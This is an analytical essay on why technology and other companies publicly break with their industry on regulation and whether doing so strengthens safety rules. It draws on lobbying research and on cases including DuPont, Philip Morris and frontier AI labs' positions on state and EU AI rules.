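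### The candidate explanations

The simplest explanation is the cost of compliance. A company may support a rule because it already does most of what the rule requires, or because the rule barely affects its business. If so, the company that breaks with the others should be the one that would have to spend the least extra to comply.

A company can also profit from a rule that costs it something, if the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with a price war. A company that cuts its prices to drive out a rival loses money at once and earns it back only if the rival leaves. If it raises the rival's costs instead, the rival sells less right away, so the company can raise its own prices or take a larger share of the market. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard that costs its supporter almost nothing.

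Critics often apply this idea to AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology companies have strong incentives to describe problems in ways that favour the rules they can most easily satisfy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is also sceptical of government regulation, but notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than try to create new barriers.

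A company may also break with the others to win the approval of customers, staff, investors or officials. If so, breaks should come from companies with well-known brands or companies facing public criticism, and they should come when the issue is in the news. If the leaders support a rule because they believe it is right, they should keep supporting it when it becomes expensive, and the company's position should change when new leaders take over.

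Other companies drop their opposition because they expect regulation to come anyway. *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (Meckling, 2015) derives four strategies, including opposition, support and hedging, from whether a rule would help or hurt a company and how much pressure to regulate the company perceives. A company that expects a rule to hurt it has reason to fight the rule while it can still block it, and to bargain over the details once it can't. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) describes companies making this change over several rounds of policymaking, some sincerely and some for strategic reasons. Meta's late support for the Kids Online Safety Act looks strategic.

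A company with any of these motives may still keep quiet about a rule it wants because it fears retaliation from its peers, its customers or the government.

### A condition for breaking with the others

These motives fit into one rough condition. A company publicly backs a rule that its peers oppose when:

gain from rivals' burden + reputational gain > own added cost + expected penalty for dissent

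In a hypothetical example, a rule requires every lab to spend $50 million on safety testing. Lab A already spends $45 million and lab B spends $10 million, so the rule costs A another $5 million and B another $40 million. B's added cost raises A's profit by $8 million. After paying its own $5 million, A is $3 million better off, so it supports the rule even if nobody gives it credit for doing so.

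Now suppose that A has a 10% chance of losing $100 million of business if it speaks out, an expected penalty of $10 million. Speaking out would then bring a gain of $8 million at a total cost of $15 million, so A stays silent. It would need a reputational gain of more than $7 million to speak out.

A company breaks with the others in favor of looser regulation when the money it saves by refusing a rule, plus any credit it gets for refusing, is worth more than the penalty. When Meta declined to sign the EU's AI code, for example, the likely penalty was closer attention from the AI Office.

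The $8 million is the most doubtful number in the example. Testing is mostly a fixed cost, so B pays about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Serving one more customer costs B no more than before, so B has little reason to raise its prices, and A wins little business from B. According to Salop and Scheffman, the strategy is profitable when rivals' higher costs push up the price by more than the supporter's own average cost rises. A testing rule would do that only if it made B release models later, spend less on training them or leave the market.

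Small companies are the most likely to break with the joint position over a fixed compliance cost, but the recent AI laws mostly exempt them. Anthropic cites this exemption in reply to its critics, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*. The exemption doesn't fully answer those critics, because a start-up that hopes to outgrow it still has to plan for the laws.

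The condition also assumes that A's support decides whether the rule passes, which is rarely true. If A's support raises the chance of passage by only 10 percentage points, A's $3 million stake in the rule counts for only $300,000 in its decision whether to speak. A reputational gain or penalty of $1 million would matter more, because A gets it for speaking, whether or not the rule passes. So a company's public position may reveal less about what the rule would cost it than about how it expects its audience to react.

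### Evidence from climate and trade policy

Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, worked out how large a cost advantage a company needs before it gains from regulation. In the basic model, two companies sell the same product, and a rule of strictness *r* adds *r*/*F* to the cost of each unit. *F* measures how well prepared a company is, so a high *F* means a low cost. Each company chooses how much to produce, and company 1's profit is

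(1/9) × (α + *r*γ)², where γ = 1/*F*₂ − 2/*F*₁

and α stands for the size of the market. Profit rises with *r* only if γ is positive, which requires *F*₁ to be more than twice *F*₂. In other words, the rule has to add more than twice as much to the rival's unit cost as to the company's own. A small advantage isn't enough, because a company's own extra costs reduce its sales twice as much as its rival's extra costs increase them.

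The threshold rises when the rule doesn't apply to some competitors. With two domestic companies and one foreign one, Kennard's formula requires a threefold advantage instead of a twofold one. American safety laws mostly don't reach the Chinese labs that American labs compete with, so under this model, support for those laws is harder to explain as a commercial tactic. Support for chip controls is easier to explain that way, since the controls burden Chinese labs directly.

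Kennard then looked at which companies lobbied for the cap-and-trade climate bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2009. The full sample had 8,216 publicly traded companies in 276 industries, but missing data cut the two main regressions to 2,722 and 531 companies. A company counted as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. To estimate how much the bill would cost each company's competitors, Kennard measured how many competitors were in areas that relied on coal power or had coal reserves.

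Companies whose competitors were more exposed to coal were more likely to lobby for the bill. When competitors' exposure was one standard deviation above average, the probability was about 70% higher than the base rate. The company's own exposure had a small effect that wasn't statistically significant. These results are correlations, and a company's address is a crude guide to its costs, but the results suggest that companies care more about how their costs compare with their rivals' than about the costs themselves.

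In one of Kennard's examples, Xcel Energy opposed a renewable energy standard that Colorado's voters approved in 2004. Xcel then found that the standard hurt its main competitors, which ran older gas plants, much more than it hurt Xcel. In 2007 Xcel joined the campaign for a stricter standard.

The structure of an industry may also matter. Bombardini and Trebbi (2011), in *Competition and Political Organization*, used federal lobbying reports from 1999 to 2001 to study when American companies lobbied on trade by themselves and when they used a trade association. Their main comparisons covered 286 to 346 sectors, depending on the data available. In the average sector, individual companies did about two-thirds of the spending.

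Companies lobbied alone more often where a few of them dominated the market and where customers couldn't easily swap one product for another. The sectors with the least interchangeable products scored 18 to 28 percentage points higher on an estimated tendency to lobby alone. The difference in the actual share of spending was smaller, about 4 to 6 points, partly because many sectors were already at one extreme. Bombardini and Trebbi explain the pattern with tariffs. A tariff on one company's product is worth little if customers can switch to a domestic competitor, so companies with similar products do better by asking for protection together.

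Frontier AI has few companies, so this finding suggests that individual labs will lobby a lot. It doesn't predict whether they will contradict each other. A company that lobbies alone for its own tariff isn't opposing its peers, and a safety law usually applies to all the large labs, much like a tariff on a whole sector.

The best evidence on retaliation comes from companies that wanted to break with their peers but didn't. *Breaking ranks* (Drahos, 2025) draws on 71 confidential interviews about federal limits on methane leaks from American oil and gas sites. Under President Obama, more than 30 companies publicly opposed the limits or asked for weaker ones. A few privately supported them, but none said so in public. One executive recalled, "We weren't going to take on API", meaning the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association. Companies that spoke out on particular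 provisions got calls from other chief executives or were shut out of association meetings.

Some also feared that any support would encourage officials to demand more, a worry Drahos calls precipitation risk. For the same reason, a lab might hesitate to endorse a modest bill if it expected lawmakers to follow it with a stricter one, as they have in several states.

Twelve companies, including ExxonMobil, BP and Shell, broke with the industry after President Trump took office and moved to repeal the limits on methane. By then leaks had become cheaper to find and fix, several large companies had already reduced theirs, and investors were pressing them to do more. The American Petroleum Institute itself came to support limits under President Biden. The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that companies mainly give in to rules they can't stop, because the twelve spoke up while the government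 was removing the rule. However, they expected state rules to spread, and some wanted a single federal standard instead.

Drahos relies partly on people's memories of their own motives, and they may remember those motives as better than they were. But the executives who admitted to keeping quiet had little to gain from making that up. If retaliation was this effective among oil companies, a list of public breaks leaves out many companies that privately disagreed.

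*Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) has the largest dataset on reputation and conviction, with 9,917 public stances that language models identified from 836 large American companies between 2008 and 2025. The stances cover nine issues, such as climate change, abortion and guns. Companies that sell to consumers took 0.24 more stances a year than companies that sell to other businesses, a gap of about 40% of the average. Companies also spoke up most in months when the news or Google searches focused on an issue. Both patterns are what one would expect if companies care about their public image.

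Companies with more Democratic employees, executives and directors also took more liberal stances. Most of these links shrank when Conway and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, but the link with directors' politics remained. A company's customers and costs don't usually change when a few directors do, so this is decent evidence that leaders' own views have some effect. The finding may not apply to AI rules, because only 3% of the stances supported a policy by citing the company's interests, whereas a lab that comments on an AI safety law is talking about its main business.

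### Evidence on AI companies

Researchers have begun to study how AI companies try to influence policy, but their data mostly describe the companies' positions without explaining them. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) examined the 10,068 responses to the White House's request for ideas on its AI Action Plan, using a language model to sort the full set and a close reading of 45 responses, including 16 from large technology companies. The industry broadly wanted light regulation, but older suppliers of business technology tended to emphasise responsible use, while frontier labs and internet platforms tended to emphasise speed. Hardly any company other than Anthropic made safety its theme.

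That exception is hard to explain by business model, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell much the same thing. They differ more in what they lobby for than in how much they spend on it. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that in the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1 million, a record for each. Anthropic has committed much more to elections, promising a total of $40 million to Public First Action by July, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and other AI giants stand on regulation*. Anthropic must want AI rules badly to spend that much on them, but it could want them for the public's benefit or its own.

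The number of lobbyists isn't enough to predict which company will break with the others either. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and noted that companies, trade associations and non-profits often hire the same lobbyists. A lobbyist who works for both a lab and its trade association has a reason to discourage a public quarrel between them.

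The evidence a company offers might help readers judge its sincerity. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and law. The study didn't record which side each commenter took, so it can't show whether dissenters argue more carefully than their peers. None of these studies estimates what makes one AI company more likely than another to break with the rest.

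### How the explanations fit the cases

Without such an estimate, the best available test is to compare the explanations with known breaks. In the table, "yes" means an explanation points towards the break the company made. For a looser break, the first column therefore shows whether refusing the rule helped the company more than it would have helped its peers, and the last column shows whether the rule looked avoidable. The ratings are judgements, and several are debatable.

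| Break | Better for the company than for its peers | Burdens rivals | Wins public credit | Fits the pressure to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T adopts the Clipper chip, 1993 (stricter) | Yes, officials promised orders | No | No | Partly |
| Yahoo refuses surveillance directives, 2007 (looser) | No | No | No, the case was secret | No |
| Microsoft switches on Do Not Track, 2012 (stricter) | Yes, it relied less on ads than Google | Yes | Yes | Partly |
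| Twitter rejects limits on disclosure, 2014 (looser) | Yes, broad bands hid its low figures | No | Yes | No |
| Oracle, IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise back SESTA, 2017 (stricter) | Yes, they hosted little public content | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Microsoft asks for a facial recognition law, 2018 (stricter) | Yes, Amazon sold more to police | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Apple plans to scan phones for abuse images, 2021 (stricter) | No | No | Partly | Partly |
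| X leaves the disinformation code, 2023 (looser) | Partly, it had less reporting to do | No | Partly | No |
| Snap backs the Kids Online Safety Act, 2024 (stricter) | No, the bill covers Snapchat | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Anthropic opposes the state-law moratorium, 2025 (stricter) | Partly, it already had a safety plan | No | Yes | No |
| Meta refuses the EU's AI code, 2025 (looser) | Partly, perhaps because of copyright | No | No | No |
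| xAI signs one chapter of the code, 2025 (looser) | Partly, it disliked the copyright terms | No | No | No |
| Anthropic backs California's SB 53, 2025 (stricter) | Partly, though its main rivals had plans too | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 (stricter) | No, it lost the work | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic backs the Massachusetts evaluations, 2026 (stricter) | Partly, it already wrote risk reports | Partly | Yes | Partly |
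| Anthropic leaves ITI over chip bills, 2026 (stricter) | Yes, it sells no chips | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Relative cost and public credit each fit 12 of the 16 breaks at least partly, but relative cost is the more useful predictor. Almost any company could win some credit by supporting a popular safety rule, so the hope of credit doesn't help us predict which one will. Relative cost often helps because it depends on a company's business. Anyone who compared the businesses of Oracle and Google in 2017 could have guessed that Oracle would be more willing to weaken Section 230.

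A wish to raise rivals' costs fits only seven of the breaks, even partly, and in all seven the dissenter could also expect some public credit. Neither that nor pressure to regulate explains any of the looser breaks. Yahoo, Twitter, X, Meta and xAI all resisted when a law already bound them or was about to, so a company that sees regulation coming doesn't always try to please the regulator.

Yahoo, Apple, Snap and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon are counterexamples to the cost explanation. Apple's plan also put its reputation for privacy at risk. Reputation better explains Snap's support, because Snap needed goodwill while families were suing it, though the support may also have been sincere.

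Relative cost also does little to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI acted differently in all three disputes. Neither company sells chips, both had published safety plans before SB 53, and both had a commercial interest in limits on open-weight models. Low cost seems necessary but not sufficient for a company to break with the others.

Formal governance is not a good predictor of which company will break with the others. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public mission against profit, and a trust with no financial stake in the company helps choose its board. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in 2025, under the control of a non-profit foundation. Both structures were supposed to protect a mission, but the companies still disagreed about Massachusetts. The people at a company probably matter more than its legal form. Anthropic's founders left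 OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, and people who shared those concerns had more reason to join them.

### When interest and conviction point in different directions

We can't infer much about Anthropic's motives from its support for SB 53. Its leaders say they believe in disclosure, but the law also required little that the company wasn't already doing, and endorsing it was good publicity. Under the condition above, a company that gains $3 million from a rule will support it whether or not its leaders care about safety, so we learn about their convictions only when the company acts against its interests.

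Yahoo in 2007 is the clearest case. The directives burdened it no more than its peers, customers could not reward it for refusing because of the secrecy, and it kept appealing after the court had ordered it to comply. Yahoo may have worried about how users would react if they found out, but the other companies complied despite facing the same risk.

Twitter differs from the other cases because its leadership changed while the rule stayed the same. It left the EU's disinformation code after Elon Musk bought the company, even though the approaching Digital Services Act should have made staying more attractive. Musk was also cutting costs, so the owner's beliefs weren't the only thing that had changed. Still, Twitter followed the same pattern that Conway and colleagues found with company boards, and its new owner had strong, well-known views.

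Musk's motives are harder to infer from his record on AI. In a 2024 statement quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), he said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, and he supported SB 1047 although it would have covered xAI. His support suggests conviction, but he may also have had a competitive motive, because the bill would have burdened OpenAI too, and OpenAI was further ahead. A year later xAI rejected two of the three chapters of the EU's code. It accepted the one on catastrophic risks, which is at least consistent with what Musk had said.

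Anthropic knew before it refused the Pentagon's terms that the government was threatening to blacklist it. If its leaders saw a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 billion in revenue, for example, the expected loss was $200 million, on top of a contract worth up to $200 million that competitors were ready to take. If they weighed the risk with any care, reputation and conviction together had to be worth more to them than that. Reputation could account for a good part of that value, because researchers who joined Anthropic for its principles might have left if it had given in, and a frontier lab can't easily replace its best researchers. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic would give up money for its position, but weaker evidence that its motive was purely moral.

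Anthropic's leaked federal bill, however, suggests that conviction alone did not drive its positions. The bill's court procedure and self-certified evaluators would ease the burden on a large lab, and they fell short of what Dario Amodei had publicly asked for. Anthropic had reasons to be cautious about giving officials emergency powers, but if it were acting only on conviction, it should have asked for stronger provisions, at least as an opening offer.

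## Does a break in the industry's position lead to stronger or weaker safety rules?

We have to judge the effect of a break separately from the company's motives, because a company can help pass a good law for selfish reasons or weaken one out of conviction. We should check whether a rule passes, how strict its text is, and whether companies then behave differently or fewer people get hurt. These outcomes often differ. FOSTA passed the Senate 97 to 2, but in a narrower form than its sponsors had first written, and there is no good evidence that it reduced trafficking. People who praise a company for helping to pass a safety law are usually considering only whether the law passed.

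### Why the effect is hard to measure

Suppose each of a hundred bills has an 80% chance of passing, and an endorsement from a large lab raises that to 84%. About 84 of the bills would then pass, only about four more than without the endorsements, so the lab's excellent record would make its influence look larger than it was.

Companies also choose when to endorse a bill. Drahos notes that when a rule looks likely to pass, its supporters get better access to the people who settle the details. Endorsements therefore tend to go to bills that would have passed anyway. A company may also back a moderate bill to head off a stricter one, which makes endorsed laws look mild even if the endorsement did not weaken them. Anthropic's support for SB 53, announced three days after the last cuts to the bill, could be an example.

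Outsiders rarely learn of failed breaks. A company may argue against its association's position in private and lose, or endorse a bill that dies before any reporter notices the endorsement. Hart (2003), in *Business Is Not an Interest Group*, points out that large companies use trade associations to block political strategies as well as to create them. A company that stays may therefore be privately softening its association's letters, and it gives up that influence when it leaves. ITI no longer has to satisfy Anthropic before it writes to Congress, so its letters could become more hostile to regulation. It is too early to tell whether they have.

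### Does united business usually win?

Research on business lobbying only weakly supports the idea that a united industry usually defeats regulation, so a split may not help the people who want rules.

Smith (2000), in *American Business and Political Power*, used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, a lobby for business as a whole, to study the issues that united American companies after the Second World War. Smith found that business lost in Congress on these issues unless the public supported it. According to Wilson's (2001) review of the book, Smith also found that business was more likely to win when it was less united.

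This doesn't show that unity causes defeat. Companies unite over subjects such as tax rates and air pollution, which also get the most media attention, and unions and campaign groups then organise against the companies. If publicity causes the defeats, a company that breaks with its peers on a well-known bill may be leaving a side that would have lost anyway. Wilson admired the book but thought its argument relied too heavily on some of its statistics, given how hard it is to measure public opinion or judge whether a policy is good for business.

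Smith was also studying business as a whole, and Hart quotes the book as saying that issues that unite most companies "occur only rarely". Most issues matter to only a few companies, and business has more power over those that are narrow and obscure. The AI cases fit this pattern fairly well. The industry lost the vote on blocking state AI laws 99 to 1, after the issue had become a national argument. It did much better on California's proposal to require audits from 2030, which hardly anyone outside the field was following.

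The European evidence is more precise. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. They interviewed the officials responsible and identified 112 disputed issues, with 1,043 positions taken by companies, campaign groups and others. The officials placed each position on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the final result and what would have happened without a new law. A group's success was

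|*x* − *r*| − |*x* − *o*|

where *x* is what the group wanted, *r* is the result without a law and *o* is the actual outcome. In a dispute over noisy car tyres, manufacturers wanted no new limits (0), which was also what they would have had without a law. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limits (100), and the outcome was 75. The manufacturers scored −75 and the environmental groups scored 75.

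Across all the issues, businesses averaged about −2 and citizen groups about 25. Businesses did better on issues that caused little conflict among interest groups, where they averaged about 10, than on contested ones, where they averaged about −9.

Dür and colleagues then checked whether businesses were losing because they disagreed with each other. With other factors held constant, businesses scored 29 points below citizen groups where companies broadly agreed and 21 points below them where companies were divided. The difference is too small to show that unity hurts businesses, but they plainly still did worse than citizen groups when they were united.

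This is limited evidence about American AI laws. The Commission rarely proposes a law unless it expects the law to pass, whereas most bills in Congress fail. Also, *Interest group success* measures who got what they wanted, which may partly be luck. *Unity and conflict* (2018), a study of six EU proposals on financial regulation, found that lobbying success did depend partly on how united the financial industry was, and also on whether the industry wanted a proposal made stricter or weaker. Financial rules are technical, so unity may matter most on issues that few outsiders follow.

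Famous fights make lobbying look more effective than it is. To avoid this problem, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, asked a sample of Washington lobbyists which federal issue they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, many obscure. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for four years. By the end, policy had not changed on about six issues in ten. Where it had, large changes were more than twice as common as modest ones.

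The number of advocates on a side was only weakly linked to success, and the link wasn't statistically significant. Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources such as money and staff explained less than 5% of the difference between winners and losers. The White House mattered far more. People defending an existing policy had an estimated 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was, though the second figure is based on only twelve issues.

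One more company's support probably won't do much for a bill by itself. Businesses were on opposing sides of most of the 98 issues, so splits are too common to decide many of them. Support may do more if it wins over an official who can sign or block the bill.

One split did accompany a rule that lasted. Car manufacturers joined environmentalists in supporting limits on sulfur in petrol, which oil refiners opposed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the limits at the end of the Clinton administration, nobody seriously tried to repeal them in Congress, and the Bush administration extended them to diesel. But Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this largely to strong scientific evidence, which would have helped the rule even if the car manufacturers had stayed neutral.

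### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant danger, and argued against regulation in the meantime. In 1980 it helped organise a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist wider limits.

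DuPont later explained that the theory predicted only gradual damage, so there seemed to be time to do the research first. That was a fair reading of the science until 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which was damage on a scale nobody had expected so soon.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in 1986 DuPont's own scientists concluded that growing CFC production would significantly thin the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. DuPont decided to support an international limit. At first it hardly broke with its American peers, because it worked to persuade their industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and let the group announce the new position before DuPont did. European producers were more reluctant. They suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and accepted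 only limits that left them room to grow.

DuPont also had good business reasons to support limits on CFCs. The two main CFCs were no longer very profitable. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could make them, but customers wouldn't pay those prices unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont expected strict American rules and preferred a treaty that would bind its foreign competitors as well.

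Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It froze CFC production at 1986 levels and then cut CFC use in two steps, by a total of 50% by 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. DuPont supported this as an alternative to a faster American phase-out. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, says the company went on campaigning against effective controls even after the treaty.

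The clearer break came in March 1988. A scientific panel found that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. One of its vice-presidents had warned that another producer might announce this first and take the credit. The decision worried DuPont's allies in the Alliance, who owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on CFCs. DuPont officials said alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

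In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. American rules then went further than DuPont wanted. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers could make from scarce CFCs and set an eventual end date for the most widely used substitute, which also damaged ozone, though less. Some customers didn't buy substitutes at all. Electronics companies, for example, began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or changed their processes so the boards didn't need cleaning.

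Countries have since ended nearly all production of CFCs, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066. Few safety rules have such a clear result, though it is less clear how much credit DuPont deserves. Maxwell and Briscoe call its 1986 decision the critical moment in the controversy, but they also credit public fear of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that companies' choices of technology helped to shape the ozone rules and did not merely follow from them. This seems right about DuPont's main contribution, because once the largest producer said that substitutes were possible, other companies could no longer say that a phase-out was impractical.

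### Philip Morris and the FDA

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and sold about half of America's cigarettes, is a less flattering example. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate tobacco. The large cigarette companies sued together, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA that power. Although it had won, Philip Morris soon began to support a law that would give the FDA that power.

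Its rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the law, which critics nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". They had a serious complaint, because strict limits on advertising make it harder for a smaller brand to win customers from the market leader. A rule that looks equally strict for everyone can therefore protect the company already ahead.

Philip Morris's support was not enough to get the law passed quickly. The Senate approved a version in 2004 by 78 votes to 15, but negotiators dropped it from the final bill. Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009, after Democrats had won both chambers and the White House.

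The act let the FDA review new tobacco products, set standards for existing ones and order lower nicotine levels. It also contained terms that suited Philip Morris. The FDA could not ban cigarettes or require companies to remove all the nicotine, and brands already on sale by February 2007 could stay on the market without the review that new ones faced. Congress banned sweet flavours but exempted menthol, by far the most popular flavour. That exemption was worth even more to Lorillard, whose main brand was a menthol cigarette, so it is hard to argue that the law was written entirely for Philip Morris.

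The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which had negotiated with Philip Morris over the text, supported the act, and so did the American Cancer Society. They argued that an imperfect law was much better than leaving cigarettes almost unregulated. Other public-health specialists thought the FDA's involvement would make cigarettes seem safer than they were. Several former health secretaries objected to the exemption for menthol, which most Black American smokers preferred.

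About 21% of American adults smoked in 2009, and fewer than 12% did in 2022. But smoking had been falling for decades, Congress raised the federal cigarette tax sharply in 2009, and many people later switched to vaping, so nobody knows how much of the decline the 2009 Tobacco Control Act caused. The FDA has also been slow to use its strongest powers. It proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, but the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

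### Outcomes of the technology cases

The table applies the same three tests to the breaks by technology companies. "Firm" means the public record more or less settles the answer. "Uncertain" means the answer depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, or there are no good data.

| Break | Did it affect whether a rule passed or survived? | Did it change the text? | Did it change conduct or harm? |
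|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T adopts the Clipper chip, 1993 | No, the scheme failed (firm) | No (firm) | Hardly, since few people used the phones (firm) |
| Yahoo refuses surveillance directives, 2007 | No (firm) | No, but it produced a precedent for the government (firm) | May have made other companies readier to comply (uncertain) |
| Microsoft switches on Do Not Track, 2012 | Probably helped to sink the agreement (uncertain) | Perhaps, since the draft then ruled out defaults (uncertain) | Probably cost some users a modest protection (uncertain) |
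| Twitter rejects limits on disclosure, 2014 | No, it lost in court (firm) | Perhaps, since Congress narrowed the bands in 2015 (uncertain) | Slightly more disclosure at best (uncertain) |
| Oracle, IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise back SESTA, 2017 | May have made passage easier (uncertain) | Probably not, since opponents won the changes (uncertain) | No clear fall in trafficking, some harm to sex workers (uncertain) |
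| Microsoft asks for a facial recognition law, 2018 | Probably helped to pass one state law (uncertain) | Probably kept it milder than a moratorium (uncertain) | No good data (uncertain) |
| Apple plans to scan phones for abuse images, 2021 | No rule was at stake (firm) | No rule was at stake (firm) | No, Apple dropped the plan (firm) |
| X leaves the disinformation code, 2023 | No, the code survived (firm) | Probably not (uncertain) | No good data (uncertain) |
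| Snap, Microsoft and X back the Kids Online Safety Act, 2024 | Not so far (firm) | Yes, X helped to redraft it (firm) | No, it isn't law (firm) |
| Anthropic gives SB 1047 lukewarm support, 2024 | No, the governor vetoed it (firm) | Yes, its requests made the bill weaker (firm) | No (firm) |
| Anthropic opposes the state-law moratorium, 2025 | Probably not, since it would have failed anyway (uncertain) | Probably not (uncertain) | Probably not (uncertain) |
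| Meta refuses the EU's AI code and xAI signs one chapter, 2025 | No, the code survived (firm) | No, it was already final (firm) | Perhaps less openness about copyright (uncertain) |
| Anthropic backs SB 53, 2025 | May have helped to get it signed (uncertain) | Unknown, since the cuts came first (uncertain) | No good data on safety (uncertain) |
| Anthropic and OpenAI back the Illinois law, 2026 | Probably helped (uncertain) | Probably helped to keep the audits (uncertain) | No audits until 2028 (firm) |
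| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | No public rule changed (firm) | May have helped OpenAI get written limits (uncertain) | The military changed suppliers (firm), but its use of AI is mostly secret (uncertain) |
| Anthropic backs the Massachusetts evaluations, 2026 | Lawmakers haven't decided (firm) | Lawmakers haven't decided (firm) | Not yet (firm) |
| Anthropic leaves ITI over chip bills, 2026 | Probably had little effect (uncertain) | No known change (uncertain) | Not yet (firm) |

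Most of the firm judgements in the table are that the break had no effect. No row contains firm evidence that a break got a rule passed or reduced harm, though this is partly because influence is harder to prove than failure. The clearest effects were on the wording of bills whose sponsors wanted a company's support. Anthropic and X both changed such bills, and Anthropic's changes clearly weakened SB 1047.

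X and Meta broke with the industry toward looser rules when they refused European codes, but this did less damage than one might expect because laws backed those codes. No such law backed Do Not Track, where a break toward stricter rules probably did more harm than either refusal.

### When a break helps and when it hurts

A break is most useful when a decision is close and one more supporter could change the outcome. A governor who is unsure whether to sign a safety bill may care a good deal that a frontier lab thinks it can comply. The same endorsement matters little when a bill is about to pass 97 to 2, or when the person blocking a bill has other objections, as House leaders did with the Kids Online Safety Act.

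The company also has to be believable. DuPont was believable about substitutes because it was the largest producer and was working on them, and Anthropic could say from experience that a lab can write and publish a safety plan. A company is also more believable when it has something to lose, which is why Snap was a better witness for the Kids Online Safety Act than Oracle was for SESTA. But a company with something to gain can still be right. DuPont stood to profit from the substitutes, and it was correct that they could be made to work.

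The strictness of the rules probably depends most on whether lawmakers have settled the text before the company offers its support. If the text is still open, the company can ask for changes in return, as Anthropic did with SB 1047, whereas endorsing a settled text can only help the bill pass. But a company may bargain in private and endorse the result in public, which is why the table's row for SB 53 is so uncertain. Lawmakers could easily fix this by publishing the changes each company asks for.

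A weak text does the most damage when it limits how strict later rules can be. California's law may have had that effect in New York, but Illinois and the Massachusetts Senate could go further because no federal law stopped them. Anthropic's leaked federal draft would have prevented much of this stricter state regulation. The Montreal Protocol started as a compromise too weak to save the ozone layer, but its members could tighten it as new evidence emerged, and they agreed to a full phase-out less than three years later.

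## Have the frontier labs kept their joint safety commitments?

The frontier labs have made several joint safety commitments since 2023, but for most of that time nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept them. Outsiders have had to judge mainly from what the labs chose to publish. By contrast, governments that joined the Montreal Protocol had to report their CFC production every year.

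### The promises

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities by attacking them (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to reward people who reported security flaws, help users recognise AI-generated content, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. The last two commitments were to research social risks and to work on problems such as climate change.

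Some of these commitments were hard to break. On social risks, for example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company with such a team could claim to be doing. The July version also covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a lab in second place could release new models that the commitments didn't cover. In September the White House changed the threshold to the company's own most powerful model. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

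Soon after the first announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the Frontier Model Forum, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum is an industry body rather than a regulator, and its purpose is to do safety research and share information about risks.

The commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds above which the company considered risks intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below them. But each company set its own thresholds and could keep commercially sensitive details private. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit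 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had signed by February 2025.

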